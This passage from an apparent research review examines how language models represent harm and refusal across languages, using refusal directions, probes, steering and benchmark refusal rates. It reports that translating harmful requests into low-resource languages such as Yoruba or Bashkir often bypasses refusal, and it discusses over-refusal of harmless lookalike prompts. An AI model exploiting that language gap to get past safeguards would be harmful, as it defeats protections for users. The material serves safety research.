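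The geometry gives more support to the idea that languages share the representation to different degrees. At layer 30, from which Ivanova took the English direction, the Belarusian direction was nearly parallel to the English one, but the Bashkir direction was nearly perpendicular to it, with a cosine of about −0.01. The silhouette score, which measures how well harmful and harmless prompts separate, was 0.36 in English, 0.17 in Belarusian, 0.09 in Yoruba, 0.07 in Tajik and 0.05 in Bashkir. This order nearly matches that of the compliance rates (Yoruba's was 61.5 per cent), so Wang and colleagues' explanation that weak separation lets harmful requests through fits Ivanova's results better than it fits their own results for Llama.

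The Bashkir direction aligned better with English around layers 35 to 40, and the Tajik one around layers 20 to 25, so part of the shared representation may appear at a different depth in these languages. But Ivanova compared directions across all layers and five token positions, and the highest of so many cosine similarities tends to be somewhat above zero by chance.

The amount of training data may not be the only reason for the differences. Belarusian is closely related to Russian and uses the same alphabet, so Qwen's training on Russian may help it process Belarusian. Tajik is close to Persian but is written in Cyrillic rather than Arabic script, so training on Persian probably helps less. Translation quality may also matter. Ivanova checked the translations using her knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Persian, and was least confident about Bashkir.

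### Probes and angles in 18 languages

*Minionese*, a benchmark by Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, covers more languages and makes harmful and harmless prompts harder to tell apart. It pairs each of 385 harmful AdvBench instructions with a harmless one of similar structure and length. GPT-5.4 wrote the harmless versions by replacing the harmful phrases, and people checked them. The researchers translated both versions into 17 languages with Google Translate. They also altered the prompts in other ways, which led to different patterns of failure, but the results below are for plain translation only.

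The 18 languages form four resource tiers. Swahili is in the third tier, and Yoruba, Zulu, Scottish Gaelic, Guaraní and Javanese are in the lowest. On average, Llama-3.1-8B failed to refuse about 8 per cent of harmful requests in the highest tier and more than 70 per cent in the two lowest tiers. In Yoruba, it failed to refuse 100 per cent. Qwen2.5-7B and Aya-Expanse-8B, a multilingual model, failed to refuse about 95 per cent in Swahili.

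To test recognition, Ifebi and colleagues trained probes on prompts in each language and tested them on other prompts in the same language. In the three highest tiers, the probes' AUROC was at least 0.85 from the early layers onwards. In Yoruba and Zulu, it fell close to 0.5, which is chance level, in the late layers of all three models. The Yoruba and Zulu results are the most direct signs of failed recognition in the three studies, because the probes did not depend on similarity to English.

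Even so, the model may distinguish harmful Yoruba prompts from harmless ones in its middle layers, where refusal directions are usually most effective, and lose the distinction later. Translation errors are another possible cause. The prompts in each pair differ only in a few phrases, so if Google Translate garbles them, little may be left for any model to recognise.

The researchers next compared how the models represent harm in different languages. For each language, they combined the weights of two probes into a "harmfulness subspace" of at most two dimensions. They then measured the smallest angle between any line in that subspace and any line in the English one. This angle is zero if the subspaces share a line and 90 degrees if they are perpendicular. The angles were 40 to 65 degrees in the highest tier, depending on the model, and about 85 to 90 degrees in the lowest.

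They also looked for several independent directions that might control refusal. Starting from the English refusal direction, they fitted five perpendicular directions to separate harmful from harmless prompts by a large margin in English, with an added reward for separating them in other languages. Only the first transferred to the other languages. In Qwen, its average margin was 9.7 in English and 5.3 in the other languages, compared with 6.1 and 3.8 in Aya, and 2.8 and 0.75 in Llama. The other four directions had margins near or below zero outside English.

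Even the first direction had margins near zero in Swahili and the lowest tier. If those six margins were zero, the other 11 non-English languages would average about 8.2 in Qwen and 5.9 in Aya, close to the English values. The low averages in these two models therefore seem to come mostly from a few languages in which the direction barely works. In Llama, the same 11 languages would average 1.2, less than half the English margin, so the direction is shared more weakly across languages in general.

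Ifebi and colleagues propose two types of failure. In "subthreshold activation", which they consider the usual problem in the third tier, the model represents the harm, but too little of that representation lies along the refusal direction to trigger a refusal. In "semantic recovery failure", which they consider the problem in the lowest tier, the representation of harm itself collapses.

Their evidence for this division is mixed. They attribute the near-zero margins in the lowest tier to a collapse in the representation of harm, but a margin can also be near zero because the model represents harm along a different direction. This seems to be true of Swahili, where probes trained on Swahili worked reasonably well but the shared direction did not. Their classification by layer also found few pure failures to represent harm, even in the lowest tier.

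Results for Swahili also conflict across studies. Llama is one of the models with a near-zero margin in Swahili, yet Oppong and colleagues found substantial sharing between Swahili and English in Llama. In *TukaBench* (2026), a safety benchmark for African languages, refusals were strongest in Swahili.

### A graded account of sharing

The three studies fit an account in which sharing weakens gradually as data decreases and recognition eventually fails. In languages such as German and Spanish, a model represents harm well, and much of that representation lies along the shared direction that triggers refusal. In languages with less data, the model can still distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones, but less of the difference lies along that direction. In the least-resourced languages, the model may not understand a request well enough to recognise the harm. Wang and colleagues' explanation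 could therefore be right for Korean and Aziz and colleagues' for Burmese, but neither would be enough for Guaraní.

Tests of comprehension support the last part of this account. Nawal and colleagues found that small models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B, the model in Ivanova's experiments, mostly failed to summarise harmful requests in Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole. A model that cannot state the goal of a request is unlikely to recognise it as harmful. Larger and commercial models could summarise 60 to 95 per cent of the same requests, so whether recognition fails probably depends on the model as well as the language.

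However, poor comprehension does not necessarily lead to more harmful answers. When the small models had understood a request in one of these four languages, 71.0 per cent of their answers were harmful, compared with 67.9 per cent for the same requests in English. When they had not understood the request, 53.7 per cent were harmful, compared with 63.8 per cent in English. In the lowest tier, recognition failures may therefore account for a larger share of the non-refusals than of the harmful answers.

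*TukaBench* found similar problems with comprehension. Harmless prompts in African languages led to more off-target or incoherent replies than harmless prompts in English. But harmful prompts in Igbo led to many more such replies than those in Chichewa, although both languages are in the benchmark's lowest resource tier, so the amount of data in a language is only a rough guide to how well models understand it.

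Gemini 2.5 Flash also generally refused less often in languages with less text online. Its refusal rates in Igbo (about 50 per cent) and Hausa (about 40 per cent) were between those in Yoruba and Igala. *LSR*, the source of these figures, attributes the decline to a representation of refusal that developed around high-resource languages. But it did not examine the model's activations, and its English and African-language prompts differed in wording as well as language.

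The strongest evidence that recognition does not fail completely comes from Aziz and colleagues, who tested some of the same languages. They found that a direction from high-resource languages separated harmful from harmless prompts in Swahili, Amharic and Yoruba far better than chance, even in Llama and Qwen. This is consistent with a low retained component, because harmful prompts can still score higher than harmless ones along a direction that captures only part of their difference. However, their harmless prompts were easier to tell apart from harmful ones than those in *Minionese*. Using harmless prompts that were harder to distinguish, Balani and Panda found that an English-trained probe had an AUROC of only 0.56 in Amharic.

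### Why nearly perpendicular directions are weak evidence

Two unrelated vectors with thousands of dimensions are usually almost perpendicular, so an angle near 90 degrees is not strong evidence that two languages have separate representations. *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (Cai, Fan and Jiang, 2013) gives a precise mathematical account of this tendency. According to the textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026), the cosine between two random vectors in d dimensions is typically about 1/√d. For Qwen2.5-7B, which has 3,584 dimensions, that is 0.017, or an angle about one degree from perpendicular.

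A model's activations vary mostly along far fewer directions than they have dimensions. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) estimated that activations with 8,192 dimensions had fewer than 100 effective ones. In 100 dimensions, the cosine between two unrelated vectors would typically be between about −0.1 and 0.1. Nearly all the cosines that Oppong and colleagues report are in or near this range, so they are little evidence that the vectors are related. We cannot tell from the cosines whether the vectors are unrelated because of how the model represents harm or because the harmless texts came from different sources.

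A direction can also look unrelated because researchers estimated it from too few prompts. Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, calculated how well two estimates of the same direction should agree:

expected cosine ≈ 1 / (1 + 4/κ), where κ = nρ²/d

Here n is the number of prompts per class, half of which are used for each estimate. The separation ρ is the distance between the harmful and harmless averages, divided by the within-class standard deviation in one dimension. Varshney measured ρ for English in a small Qwen model. With 256 prompts per class, κ was between 180 and 627, and two estimates of the direction had an expected cosine of 0.98 to 0.99.

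If the averages were a tenth as far apart and nothing else changed, κ would fall a hundredfold and the expected cosine would be between 0.31 and 0.61. Estimation error can therefore make a direction look very different, but only when the separation is weak, which would itself suggest poor recognition. It probably does not explain the African results. The shortest African vector is 28 per cent as long as the English one, and with the separation reduced to 28 per cent, the formula gives an expected cosine of at least 0.78, assuming similar numbers of prompts and similar variation within each class. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) also found that about 150 samples were enough for a stable direction in most of 36 datasets.

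The angles in *Minionese* are less reliable because they come from probe weights. A probe can use some dimensions only to cancel out noise in others, so its weights may point well away from the difference between the classes. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) measured this in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B for a different distinction, whether the model recovered from a given state. The median cosine between the weights and the class difference was 0.30 in Llama and 0.23 in Qwen, or about 73 and 77 degrees. The weights also changed more than the class difference did when the training questions varied.

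Two probes trained on different English prompts might therefore have a large angle between them. Ifebi and colleagues do not report that angle, so it is unclear how much of the 40 to 65 degrees in high-resource languages is due to the difference in language. When Kompella and Mahajan compared averages instead, the Indic and English directions in Sarvam-30B had a mean cosine of 0.90, or an angle of about 26 degrees. The smaller angle may be due to the model's specialisation in Indic languages, the difference in method, or both.

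Angles between probe weights are also a poor guide to whether a probe will transfer. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, the ordinary cosine between two probes explained 56 per cent of the variation in how well one worked on the other's data, while a version that gave more weight to dimensions in which activations vary explained 98 per cent. An English direction may therefore still be useful in Yoruba, even though the angle there is nearly 90 degrees. The rise in angle from the highest to the lowest tier is still informative, because the same method produced a consistent pattern in all three models.

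### Steering Bashkir and Tajik with the English direction

Ivanova found that adding the English refusal direction to Qwen's activations reduced compliance with harmful requests from 88 to 41 per cent in Bashkir and from 92 to 43 per cent in Tajik. Removing the direction eliminated most of the few refusals that already occurred in these languages. The mechanism that produces refusals in English therefore also works in Bashkir and Tajik, but adding the direction was less effective in them than in Belarusian, where it left compliance at only 1 per cent.

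This counts against a complete disconnection of refusal, but it is not evidence that Qwen recognises harm in Bashkir or Tajik. Adding a refusal direction can also make a model decline harmless prompts, and Ivanova reports no test on those, so the extra refusals might have been just as common for them. When Kompella and Mahajan steered Sarvam-30B with its harm direction, the model refused far more of the harmful Indic requests than of the harmless ones. A similar difference in Tajik would mean that Qwen recognises at least some of the harm, while equal refusal rates would suggest that the English direction can trigger refusals even in a language where the model does not recognise harmful requests.

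## Whether probes detect harm or only surface cues

Much of the evidence that models recognise harm in Amharic or Khmer without acting on it comes from probe scores. Aziz and colleagues found that a direction from high-resource languages separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC above 0.85 in most languages. But their harmful prompts came from AdvBench and similar collections, and their harmless ones from Alpaca, so the two groups differ in many ways besides harm. Balani and Panda argue that these differences inflate the scores. When they used harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, their probes still worked in French but hardly at all in Amharic.

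### Surface cues in the standard datasets

A probe could separate AdvBench prompts from Alpaca prompts by topic, alarming words, phrasing or length, whether or not the model understands what the user wants. AdvBench prompts ask for help with crimes, while a typical Alpaca prompt asks for three tips for staying healthy. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, found that the presence or absence of a final punctuation mark alone separated the two datasets with an AUROC above 0.99, and removed these marks before fitting any probes.

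Many such cues remain after translation, so they can appear in every language of PolyRefuse. For example, a translated command is usually still a command, and a text about weapons is still about weapons. A probe that relies on these cues could transfer from English to Amharic even if the model understands only a few words of Amharic.

In *False Sense of Security*, a separate group (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested what probes learn from datasets of this kind. Their probes were more than 98 per cent accurate on new prompts from the same datasets, but a classifier that only counted words and short phrases usually exceeded 95 per cent. They then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each prompt with something innocent while keeping the grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes labelled only 8 to 37 per cent of the innocent versions as harmless.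 When GPT-4o rephrased the innocent versions of two of the datasets, that share rose to between 83 and 100 per cent. The probes had evidently learned how harmful prompts in these datasets tend to be worded.

### Harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones

To remove such shortcuts, Balani and Panda used *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), a test suite designed to catch models that refuse harmless questions because of alarming words. It has 250 safe prompts, 25 for each of ten types. Some use a word with two meanings ("Where can I buy a can of coke?") or a figure of speech. Others ask about violence in a video game, the definition of a crime or a historical event. The other 200 prompts are unsafe versions of the safe ones, made with small edits. For example, a question about how to kill a Python process becomes one about how to kill a person. There are fewer unsafe prompts because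 the two types about discrimination share one set, as do the two about privacy.

Balani and Panda describe the 200 harmful prompts as "safe requests deliberately written to resemble unsafe ones", which would make both classes harmless. But the class sizes match XSTest's, so they probably labelled the prompts correctly and only misdescribed them.

They compared two conditions, each with 200 harmful and 250 harmless prompts. The easy condition took its harmful prompts from AdvBench and its harmless ones from Alpaca, while the hard condition took both from XSTest. Prompt length partly separated harmful from harmless prompts in the easy condition but barely did so in the hard one (AUROC 0.534). They translated the prompts into nine languages with a small version of NLLB-200. For each condition, they fitted probes to the English activations, kept the probe from the layer that worked best in English,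 and applied it to the translations.

| Language | Tier | Qwen2.5-7B, easy | Qwen2.5-7B, hard | Aya-Expanse-8B, easy | Aya-Expanse-8B, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | source | 1.000 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| French | high | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.989 | 0.995 |
| Spanish | high | 1.000 | 0.990 | 0.999 | 0.992 |
| Mandarin | high | 0.999 | 0.964 | 0.997 | 0.974 |
| Vietnamese | middle | 1.000 | 0.981 | 1.000 | 0.990 |
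| Arabic | middle | 1.000 | 0.961 | 0.994 | 0.965 |
| Hindi | middle | 1.000 | 0.931 | 0.999 | 0.980 |
| Telugu | low | 0.998 | 0.791 | 0.977 | 0.804 |
| Swahili | low | 0.991 | 0.786 | 0.983 | 0.767 |
| Amharic | low | 0.977 | 0.561 | 0.912 | 0.547 |

In the easy condition, transfer was nearly perfect almost everywhere. In the hard condition, Qwen's AUROC fell by an average of 0.017 in the high-resource languages, 0.042 in the middle tier and 0.276 in the low-resource languages. The 95 per cent confidence interval for Qwen in Amharic runs from 0.496 to 0.601, so the probe may have done no better than chance. Aya's results were similar.

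The experiment shows that a high AUROC on easy prompts does not guarantee a high one on hard prompts, even in the same model and language. Balani and Panda also conclude that the representation of harm degrades in low-resource languages. Their design does not fully support this, because failed transfer from English could also mean that the model encodes harm along a different direction in those languages, as the *Minionese* results suggest for Swahili.

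Balani and Panda also tested the probes on translations of the same prompts they had used for training, and probes with so many weights can memorise those prompts. If the French version of a prompt produces nearly the same activation as the English original, the probe will label it correctly even if it has learned nothing general about harm. Some of the difference between the French and Amharic results may therefore reflect how similar the model's activations are for translations of any sentence. Testing on translations of prompts that the probe had not seen in English would remove this doubt.

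### Translation quality and tokens per word

Poor translation could also explain the pattern, since the translator was a small model and probably worked worst in the low-resource languages. Balani and Panda translated the XSTest prompts back into English and compared them with the originals using chrF, a score from 0 to 100 based on shared sequences of characters. Amharic scored lowest, at 55.5. Across the nine languages, those with lower chrF scores tended to have larger drops in AUROC on Qwen (r = −0.75), but without Amharic the correlation was weaker and no longer statistically significant (r = −0.46).

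Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese have almost equal chrF scores of about 68, but Qwen's AUROC fell by 0.208 in Telugu, 0.039 in Arabic and 0.019 in Vietnamese. Resource tier also remained correlated with the drop after Balani and Panda adjusted for chrF, with a partial correlation of 0.70 on Qwen (p = 0.04) and 0.71 on Aya (p = 0.03).

However, Telugu also breaks into more tokens than the other two languages. Developers build a model's vocabulary of tokens from its training text, so words in languages with little text tend to split into many tokens. Balani and Panda found that, for each word of the English original, Qwen needed 1.07 tokens in the Mandarin translation, 5.16 in the Amharic and 8.19 in the Telugu. They suggest that this splitting may weaken the harmfulness signal by the time the model reaches the final token.

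Once they adjusted for both chrF and tokens per word, the effect of resource tier was no longer significant.

| Partial correlation with the drop in AUROC | Qwen2.5-7B | Aya-Expanse-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Resource tier, adjusted for chrF | 0.70 (p = 0.04) | 0.71 (p = 0.03) |
| Resource tier, adjusted for chrF and tokens per word | 0.28 (p = 0.47) | 0.42 (p = 0.26) |
| Tokens per word, adjusted for chrF and tier | 0.56 (p = 0.12) | 0.55 (p = 0.13) |

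Tokens per word was not significant either, and nine languages are too few to separate three related factors. Resource tier could still matter despite losing significance. If a shortage of text causes words to split into more tokens, and this weakens the representation, then adjusting for tokens removes part of tier's effect. But tokens cannot be the whole explanation, because Hindi needs slightly more tokens per word than Amharic in Qwen (5.34), yet its AUROC fell by only 0.069, compared with 0.416 in Amharic.

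Amharic also looks unusual in behavioural results. *TukaBench* places Amharic and Hausa in similar resource tiers, but when given harmful prompts about local circumstances, GPT-4o gave off-target replies to 44 per cent in Amharic and 15 per cent in Hausa. The suggested cause is the Ge'ez script, which tokenisers split less efficiently than the Latin alphabet. Mixing English into the Amharic prompts reduced GPT-4o's off-target replies by 17 percentage points, which would be expected if it had trouble understanding the originals.

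### English double meanings in translation

Translating XSTest creates a problem that chrF can miss. Röttger and colleagues wrote the suite for English, and some of its safe prompts look harmful only because of an English word or idiom, such as a request for good ways of killing time at an airport. A word-for-word translation into Amharic might be nonsense or sound violent, so the model could reasonably represent it as harmful, and the test would be unfairly hard. A good translation would use the local idiom, and if that has nothing to do with killing, the prompt would no longer resemble a harmful one and the test would be too easy.

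Translating back into English may not reveal the first kind of error. If the translator renders "killing time" literally in both directions, the English phrase comes back unchanged and gets a perfect score, even though an Amharic reader would not have understood the Amharic version.

A rough calculation suggests how much this could matter. Homonyms and figures of speech account for 50 of the 250 safe prompts. Suppose that bad translation made all 50 indistinguishable from harmful prompts, while the other 200 still had an AUROC of 0.99. The overall figure would be

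0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.89

That is well above the 0.79 that Balani and Panda found for Qwen in Swahili. The AUROC would fall to 0.79 only if all 50 scored above every harmful prompt, and even this would not explain the 0.56 in Amharic. Errors on other types of prompt could lower the AUROC further. Balani and Panda do not report results by prompt type, so their results do not show whether the wordplay was responsible.

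### Matched prompts in English

Even in English, probes can fail to distinguish harmful requests from similar harmless ones. Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, fitted difference-in-means directions to AdvBench and Alpaca prompts in five models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, then applied them to pairs of English requests on the same topic and in a similar form. In each pair, one request asked for something harmful and the other for legitimate work, such as analysing malicious software during an authorised investigation.

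The probes' AUROC was 0.996–0.999 on the standard prompts but fell to 0.701–0.860 on the main set of 70 pairs, each made up of a harmful request and a harmless partner. (These figures are from Schwarz's current version. Balani and Panda quote a steeper fall, to 0.590–0.690.) With thresholds set on the standard data, the probes caught at least 94 per cent of the harmful requests but also flagged 69 to 99 per cent of the harmless ones. For Llama-3.1-8B, they flagged 69 of the 70 harmless requests.

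The models still encoded the difference. When Schwarz trained new classifiers on some of the pairs in three of the models and tested them on other pairs, the AUROC was between 0.980 and 0.995. A direction estimated from AdvBench and Alpaca can therefore miss a distinction that is present in the activations, even in English, which models know best. Aziz and colleagues estimated their direction from the same kind of data, so it would probably do poorly on matched prompts in both English and Amharic. A low score in Amharic would not by itself show that the model fails to recognise harm in that language. Balani and Panda's result is better evidence on this question, because they trained their hard-condition probes on the lookalikes, and the probes worked in English and French but not in Amharic.

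Matched prompts do not remove every surface cue either. A classifier given only word counts had an AUROC of 0.535 on the 70 pairs when Schwarz trained it on AdvBench and Alpaca, but 0.955 when he trained it on other matched pairs. Language models wrote the pairs, and the harmless versions probably shared telltale vocabulary. The same words may explain part of the success of the classifiers trained on activations.

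XSTest is difficult mainly because its safe and unsafe prompts resemble each other. Schwarz's probes flagged at most 1.2 per cent of its safe prompts as harmful. Llorente-Saguer's probes, trained on AdvBench and Alpaca, separated the same safe prompts from three datasets of harmful ones with an average AUROC of at least 0.975. In both tests the harmful prompts came from other datasets, so the probes could again have relied on differences between datasets. The probes in *False Sense of Security* flagged 40 to 80 per cent of XSTest's safe prompts as harmful, perhaps because some of their harmful training prompts were also short questions.

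Balani and Panda also cite Llorente-Saguer's test of ShieldGemma, a safety classifier from Google. ShieldGemma had an AUROC of 0.939 but caught only 30 per cent of harmful prompts at a threshold that flagged 1 per cent of harmless ones. This is a good reason to distrust AUROC as a guide to practical performance, but it is not evidence that ShieldGemma relies on surface cues. Any classifier can rank most prompts correctly and still perform badly at such a strict threshold.

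*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) gives a more mixed picture of what English probes detect. Tsatsos trained probes on XSTest in four models that had not yet been instruction-tuned, then tested each probe on types of prompt it had not seen, along with their unsafe contrasts. The probes' AUROC was between 0.878 and 0.931, compared with 0.728 for the best text-only classifier, so they were detecting something beyond the wording.

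Balani and Panda's English score of 0.997 is much higher, probably in part because they split the prompts into training and test sets at random. A probe could then train on one question about killing a computer program and be tested on a similar one. Instruction training seems to explain little of the difference, since Tsatsos's probes scored only about 0.90 to 0.95 when trained on the instruction-tuned versions of the four models.

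Tsatsos then tested the XSTest probes on OR-Bench, a separately developed benchmark that includes harmless prompts written to sound harmful. The probes' AUROC fell to between 0.669 and 0.840, compared with 0.640 for the text-only classifier. The probes flagged 59 to 81 per cent of the toxic prompts and at most 3 per cent of ordinary Alpaca instructions, but they also flagged 29 to 42 per cent of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful. So even in English, these probes respond partly to whether a prompt sounds harmful.

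### Whether the models understand the languages

A high harmfulness score would be surprising in a language the model barely understands. The table shows the percentage scores of Aziz and colleagues' models on Global-MMLU before steering. Global-MMLU is a multiple-choice exam on which guessing would score 25%.

| Model | Swahili | Amharic | Sinhala | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26.9 | 26.2 | 28.0 | 27.9 |
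| Gemma-2-9B | 28.9 | 23.1 | 27.7 | 23.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 34.5 | 30.3 | 33.4 | 25.3 |

Qwen did barely better than guessing in all four languages. These scores make it doubtful that the model worked out what each request was asking, though they do not show that it understood nothing, since a model can also fail an exam question because it does not know the subject or does not answer in the expected format. It could often separate AdvBench from Alpaca just by recognising a few words for weapons, drugs or hacking, and some technical terms may be loanwords from English. Distinguishing a harmful question about a weapon from a harmless one takes more comprehension, and the English-trained probes failed to do this in Amharic.

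The simplest way to reconcile the two sets of results is probably that, in low-resource languages, small models often detect that a request is about something dangerous but are much worse at telling whether the request itself is harmful. Whether that counts as recognising harm depends on how demanding the definition is. As Aziz and colleagues argue, the information is not completely absent, but recognition is weaker than in English.

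Gemma's results are hard to reconcile with this account. Its exam scores in Amharic and Yoruba were slightly below chance, yet without steering it refused 73 per cent of harmful Amharic prompts and only 14 per cent of harmless ones. Either it used topic cues very effectively, or the exam scores greatly understate its comprehension.

More capable models can distinguish safe from unsafe prompts about the same scenario in African languages. Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *AfriGuard*, used the language model Grok 3 to write safe and unsafe English prompts about the same local scenarios. They translated these into ten African languages, including Amharic, Swahili and Yoruba, and native speakers checked the results. A 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model with additional training on African languages labelled the prompts as safe or unsafe with an average F1 of 90.6 per cent, and commercial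 models generally did well too. Many of the translated prompts must therefore have kept enough information for a model to tell whether they were harmful.

Azime and colleagues also used a model as a judge to score replies to the prompts from 0 to 100. Llama-3.1-8B, which Aziz and colleagues also studied, scored 74.1 for language quality in English but 8.4 in the African languages. Its score for handling risk fell from 76.0 to 32.2. According to the judge, models often failed to help with a harmful request only because their replies were incomplete or garbled.

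### What a weak signal can still do

Aziz and colleagues reasonably reply that even a weak or shifted signal can support selective refusal. How useful it is depends on the AUROC. If harmful and harmless scores follow bell curves of equal width, as in the earlier invented example, the AUROC determines how well the best threshold can separate them. The table applies this to Qwen's results in the hard condition.

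| Language | AUROC | Harmful refused (%) | Harmless lookalikes refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.993 | 96 | 4 |
| Swahili | 0.786 | 71 | 29 |
| Amharic | 0.561 | 54 | 46 |

In Swahili this would give a refusal selectivity of 42 points. Unmodified Qwen scored only 14 on the easier PolyRefuse prompts, so even the weaker signal could improve its refusals. Most everyday requests resemble Alpaca more than XSTest, so the model would wrongly refuse far fewer of them. The wrong refusals would mainly affect people with legitimate questions about medicine, crime or security. In Amharic, a threshold on this probe would do little more than refuse half of such questions at random.

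The gate that Aziz and colleagues built improved refusals in Amharic. In Gemma, for example, it raised refusals of harmful prompts by 19 points and of harmless ones by only 2. However, the harmless prompts were the easy ones from PolyRefuse, so the gate could have done this by detecting dangerous topics.

Harmless prompts that differ only slightly from harmful ones may be a bigger problem for refusal than those results suggest. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) reports that an instruction-tuned Llama model refused 25.0 per cent of such prompts in Amharic, compared with 5.9 per cent in Chinese. Additional multilingual safety training reduced both figures to zero. Aziz and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B refused only 7.0 per cent of the harmless Amharic prompts from PolyRefuse.

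### The missing test

No study has yet steered general-purpose models on matched prompts written by native speakers of languages such as Amharic and Yoruba. Native speakers could write pairs that share a topic and vocabulary in their own language, which would avoid having to translate English wordplay. Researchers would then apply the same steering to both prompts in each pair, without a gate, and compare the refusals, as Kompella and Mahajan did with Sarvam-30B, a model specialised in Indic languages.

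Balani and Panda propose a slightly different experiment, which is to add the English direction and check whether the probe's separation on hard prompts recovers. Adding the same vector to every prompt shifts all the scores at that layer by the same amount, so it cannot change the AUROC there. It could change the AUROC only at later layers, so the model's refusals would be more useful to measure.

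The AfriGuard prompts could be used for something close to the missing test in African languages. There are nearly 1,000 test prompts in each language, although a language model first wrote them in English. Any such test would have to include a classifier that uses only the words, since Schwarz found that even carefully matched pairs can differ in vocabulary.

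## How the choice of measure, layer and token changes the answer

Studies of the same language in similar models can reach opposite conclusions about whether a model recognises harmful requests. This has happened with Yoruba, for which four studies measured how well a Qwen model separates harmful prompts from harmless ones.

| Study | Model | Harmless prompts | Layer | Measure | Result for Yoruba |
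|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Alpaca | about 15–19 of 28 | Silhouette score | 0.288, the highest outside English |
| Ivanova | Qwen2.5-14B | Alpaca | 30 of 48 | Silhouette score | 0.085, a quarter of the English score |
| Aziz and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Alpaca | 15 of 28 | AUROC of a direction from high-resource languages | Far above chance |
| *Minionese* | Qwen2.5-7B | Close rewrites of the harmful prompts | Late layers | AUROC of a probe trained on Yoruba | Close to chance |

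The two silhouette studies both used PolyRefuse and found similar scores in English (0.389 and 0.356), so the prompts probably do not explain the difference in Yoruba. But the models differ in size, and the researchers measured them at different depths. The scores are also a poor guide to how often a model refuses. The smaller model had a much higher score in Yoruba but refused 26.0 per cent of harmful Yoruba requests, compared with 38.5 per cent for the larger model.

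The conflict between the two AUROC results is more surprising. A probe trained on Yoruba can use any feature that separates harmful from harmless Yoruba prompts, so with enough examples it should do at least as well as a direction taken from other languages. Here the direction from other languages did better. The type of probe is therefore unlikely to explain the difference, which probably comes from the harmless prompts, the layer, or both.

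Even measured refusal rates differ between studies. Wang and colleagues and Aziz and colleagues both gave Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B the 572 harmful Yoruba requests in PolyRefuse. WildGuard, which was given English translations of the replies, classified 26 per cent of Qwen's replies and 43 per cent of Gemma's as refusals. GPT-4o-mini classified 44 per cent of Qwen's and 67 per cent of Gemma's as refusals.

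### What each measure answers

| Measure | What it tests | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | Whether harmful prompts score above harmless ones | Whether any score is high enough to cause a refusal |
| Silhouette score | Whether the prompts form two compact, distant clusters | Whether the gap lies along a direction that affects refusal |
| Cosine | Whether the harmful–harmless difference points the same way in two languages | The size of the difference and the spread of the prompts |
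| Retained component | How much of the English difference reappears in another language | The spread of the prompts, and any difference at right angles to the English one |
| Refusal after steering | Whether a direction can change the reply | Whether the model recognised the harm, unless harmless prompts get the same treatment |

An invented example shows how far these measures can disagree. Suppose that in English the average harmful prompt lies 10 units from the average harmless one. In three low-resource languages, A, B and C, the averages are only 1 unit apart along the English direction, so the retained component is 10 per cent. The averages in A and B don't differ in any other direction, but those in C are 10 units apart in total, almost at right angles to the English difference.

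Suppose also that the prompts in each group vary in 100 directions and follow a bell curve with the same spread σ in each. Then, along the English direction,

AUROC = Φ(1 / (σ√2))

A spread of 0.3 gives Φ(2.36) = 0.99, and a spread of 1 gives Φ(0.71) = 0.76. The silhouette score depends instead on L, the full distance between the averages, and on the typical distance a between two prompts in the same group:

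silhouette ≈ 1 − a / √(a² + L²), where a = σ√200

| Invented language | L | Cosine with English | Retained (%) | Spread | AUROC, English direction | AUROC, own direction | Silhouette |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1.0 | 10 | 0.3 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.03 |
| B | 1 | 1.0 | 10 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.00 |
| C | 10 | 0.1 | 10 | 1 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.18 |

Low retention alone therefore does not show that recognition is absent. In A, adding a suitable constant to every score would make the model refuse 95 per cent of harmful prompts and only 5 per cent of harmless ones. In C, the model separates harmful from harmless prompts perfectly, but steering along the English direction would work badly because most of the difference between them lies along other directions.

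Language A also shows that a very low silhouette score can accompany an almost perfect ranking. The prompts vary in 99 directions unrelated to harm, and this variation is much larger than the gap between the averages. Ivanova's scores of 0.05 to 0.09 for Bashkir, Tajik and Yoruba are therefore compatible with either good or poor recognition. *Minionese* first projected the activations onto the few dimensions that its probes had picked out, so its silhouette scores are not comparable with hers. The projection should remove much of the irrelevant variation, yet Guaraní still scored near or below zero at every layer of all three models.

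Real results contain similar disagreements. Oppong and colleagues took the dot product of each language's difference vector with the English one and got 20.0 for Twi in Qwen and 4.7 for Swahili in Llama. Twi's figure is higher, but the two models differ in scale. The English vector's dot product with itself is 234 in Qwen and 17 in Llama, so Twi retained only 8.6 per cent of the English difference and Swahili 27.3 per cent.

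In Mistral, the Swahili difference vector pointed slightly away from the English one (cosine −0.15), but a probe trained on English classified harmful Swahili questions as unsafe with fairly high confidence. Oppong and colleagues suggest that the probe responded to broad features of unsafe text. But their confidence figures cover only harmful questions, so a probe that labelled all Swahili text as unsafe would also have scored well. An AUROC calculated on both harmful and harmless Swahili questions would distinguish between these explanations.

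Cosine similarity does not reliably predict causal effects either. Ivanova found that removing the Tajik direction eliminated many of the model's refusals in English and Belarusian, even though that direction was nearly perpendicular to the English one at layer 30.

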